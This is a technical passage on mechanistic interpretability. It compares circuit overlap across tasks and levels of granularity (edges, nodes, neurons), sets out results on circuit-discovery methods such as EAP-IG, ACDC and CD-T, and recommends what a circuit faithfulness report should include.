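Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits for different tasks. They measured overlap as the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category (for example, "gems" for diamonds) had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit is much larger, which probably explains the difference. Two circuits for comparing numbers had a similar overlap, 0.64, and each did well on the other's task.

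The comparison also depended on whether overlap was measured in nodes or edges. Every pair of tasks had a node overlap of at least 0.25, while edge overlaps were often between 0.05 and 0.15. Naming categories looked closely related to the capitals tasks only when the comparison used nodes.

Some of this difference is to be expected by chance. If two circuits each contain a share p of all units, picked at random, their overlap is about

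p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

Two randomly chosen circuits have an expected overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.01 if each has 2 percent of the edges, and 0.14 if each has a quarter of the nodes. The same overlap can therefore be strong evidence of a shared mechanism at one level of detail and no evidence at another.

### One question at three levels

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) later asked the same question about edges, nodes and neurons. Their study builds on a debate in neuroscience over whether the human brain has a language network that responds to well-formed language but not to mathematics or reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that language models might reason better if they were divided in the same way, with one part for formal skills, such as grammar, and others for functional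 skills, such as recalling facts. Hanna and colleagues tested whether models already develop this division during training.

They chose five formal and five functional tasks. The formal tasks include subject–verb agreement and the plural of invented words ("one trult", "two trults"). The functional tasks include recalling capitals and tracking which object is in which box. They studied five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task and model, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that recovered at least 85 percent of the model's performance.

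The formal circuits shared only slightly more edges with one another than with the functional circuits, which is evidence against a single region for formal language. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, 0.11 between two functional ones, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional circuit. Circuits for similar tasks overlapped more. For example, the circuits for three functional tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects had an average overlap of 0.27.

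Every circuit contained every MLP, and most of what the circuits all shared was connections between MLPs. Removing the shared parts at least halved each circuit's size but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The median faithfulness was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 when the circuit and the task were of different kinds. This points to a weak division between the two kinds, since a formal circuit typically recovered only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task. The researchers repeated both comparisons with nodes and with neurons.

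| Finding | Edges | Nodes | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most circuits overlap little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal circuits share a common region | No | No | No |
| Circuits do better on other tasks of their own kind | Slightly | Clearly | Clearly |
| Size of a circuit | 0.7% of the model for agreement, 3% for the colors of objects | About 25% of the model on average | Closer to the node circuits |

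The finding that there is no shared formal region is the more secure of the two, because it holds at every level of detail. The division in what the circuits can do also appears at every level, but it is stronger for some units than for others, and a reader who saw only the edge results might reasonably doubt it.

Circuit size may account for part of this. Hanna and colleagues explain that node circuits are larger because including a node amounts to including all its outgoing edges. The difference is smaller than the figures of 25 percent of nodes and 3 percent of edges suggest, because an edge is useful only if the nodes at both ends are in the circuit. If edges were spread evenly, a quarter of the nodes would have about a sixteenth of the edges between them, or 6 percent. This is still more than 3 percent, so a node circuit leaves more of the model intact and has a better chance of doing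 a task it wasn't selected for. But extra size should help with both kinds of task, so it doesn't explain why formal circuits do better on formal tasks.

The neuron results also depend on what counts as a neuron. The neurons scored in the study are the individual numbers in the output that a head or an MLP adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they used the activations inside the MLP, so the finding that neuron circuits are about as large as node circuits might not hold for neurons in the usual sense.

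Nodes and neurons can also rank differently because of how the study calculates their scores. A node's estimated effect is the signed sum of its neurons' effects. If one neuron has an effect of +3 and another has −3, the node scores 0 and drops out of the circuit, even though both neurons would rank highly on their own. The same cancellation can hide an arrow between two groups.

The researchers used only the 85 percent threshold and note that a different one might change the results. They also left out circuits with edges between individual neurons, because these would take too much computation.

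### Merging across positions

A circuit that merges a component's token positions into one node can show which features the model uses, but not how information moves through the prompt.

Merging shrinks graphs the most in image models. The model that *DifFRACT* studies has 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. Merging reduces the median graph for an image feature from 10,356 nodes to roughly 900 to 1,000. Adding up a feature's edges over all positions preserves the total influence on the target exactly. The merged node also keeps a list of where the feature is active and how strongly.

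When a diagram merges a feature's edges across positions, opposing effects can cancel out. Suppose a prompt asks for a red ball next to a blue cube, and a "red" feature adds 3 to some target at the ball and subtracts 3 at the cube. The merged edge is zero, although the feature matters in both places. The list of activations would show that the feature is active at both, but not that its effects have opposite signs. Someone studying why a color spreads to the wrong object would need the separate edges.

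*DifFRACT* makes a separate graph for each of the four steps in which the model produces an image. In the first step, about 90 percent of the influence in the graphs comes from the text, and in the last step only about 5 percent does. Experiments on the model support this difference. Suppressing a group of text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72 percent of the images, but suppressing it in the last two steps never did. A single graph for all four steps would not have shown when the group matters.

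### The cost of a finer circuit

Researchers have since tried to make scores easier to compare. The 2025 benchmark MIB ranks discovery methods on a fixed set of tasks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents *CircuitKIT*, a library that runs many discovery methods and reports several scores for each circuit. The table shows six methods on the two-name task in GPT-2 small, with heads and MLPs as nodes. "Patching" replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt, and "zero" removes it. "Known heads" is the share of 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit that appear among the method's top nodes.

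| Method | How it finds the circuit | Patching | Zero | Known heads | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Gradients at one point | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP-IG | Gradients at several points | 1.00 | 0.70 | 60% | 87 |
| EAP-GP | Gradients along a path adapted to the model | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 |
| ACDC | Removes edges one at a time | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | Learns which parts to keep | 0.49 | 0.71 | 33% | 63 |
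| CD-T | Traces the relevant part of each activation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 |

The times include the two tests. ACDC took almost an hour because it runs the model for every edge it considers. Its low scores are partly due to the comparison, which requires a fixed number of nodes even though ACDC sets its own number of edges.

In the *CircuitKIT* results, the discovery method EAP-GP is far ahead of IBCircuit with patching and far behind it with zero ablation. Seth and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues for the claim that a different ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, but Miller and colleagues conclude more cautiously that comparing methods with a "ground truth" found by another ablation can mislead.

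CD-T scores well on both tests without finding any of the known heads. Twelve of its top 15 nodes are MLPs, which Wang and colleagues could not include in their circuit because they counted only attention heads as nodes. The lack of overlap therefore comes from the choice of units as well as the method.

A perfect score can also be weak evidence for a circuit. On the same task in Gemma-2-2B, EAP-IG's circuit scored 1.00 with patching but performed only 1.2 times as well as a random circuit of the same size. It scored 0.24 with zero ablation.

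*CircuitKIT* can also score individual neurons, which Seth and colleagues say takes more computation. GPT-2 small has 156 nodes (144 heads and 12 MLPs). Each head has 64 channels, and by default the library counts the 768 numbers in each MLP's output as its neurons, for a total of 18,432 units. If it uses the 3,072 neurons inside each MLP instead, the total is 46,080. In principle, gradient methods can score all of these units in the same passes through the model, but the library can't run ACDC at this level. Reading the circuit may take more work than computing the scores, because a circuit with a quarter of the 18,432 units would have about 4,600 items, which someone would have to group before anyone could read it.

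### What a comparable score has to include

A report of a circuit's score should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. For the Dallas question, an invented example might read as follows:

- **Circuit:** 40 transcoder features at specific token positions, connected by 90 edges.
- **Test:** We kept only these edges. All other edges, including those from error nodes, carried activations from the same question about a city in another state.
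- **Measure:** The difference between the logits of the right capital and the other state's capital, averaged over 50 prompts before we calculated the ratio.
- **Result:** Faithfulness was 0.82, and half of the prompts scored between 0.60 and 1.05. Random circuits with the same number of features and edges averaged 0.09.

If the test leaves the error nodes intact, they can carry information about Dallas to the answer, making the features appear to contribute more than they do.

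An ablation test that keeps all the features in a grouped diagram's boxes gives the same result however those features are grouped, as do completeness and replacement scores. It also doesn't check the arrows between boxes. To test those, researchers would also have to ablate the edges between boxes with no arrow between them, and report that score separately.
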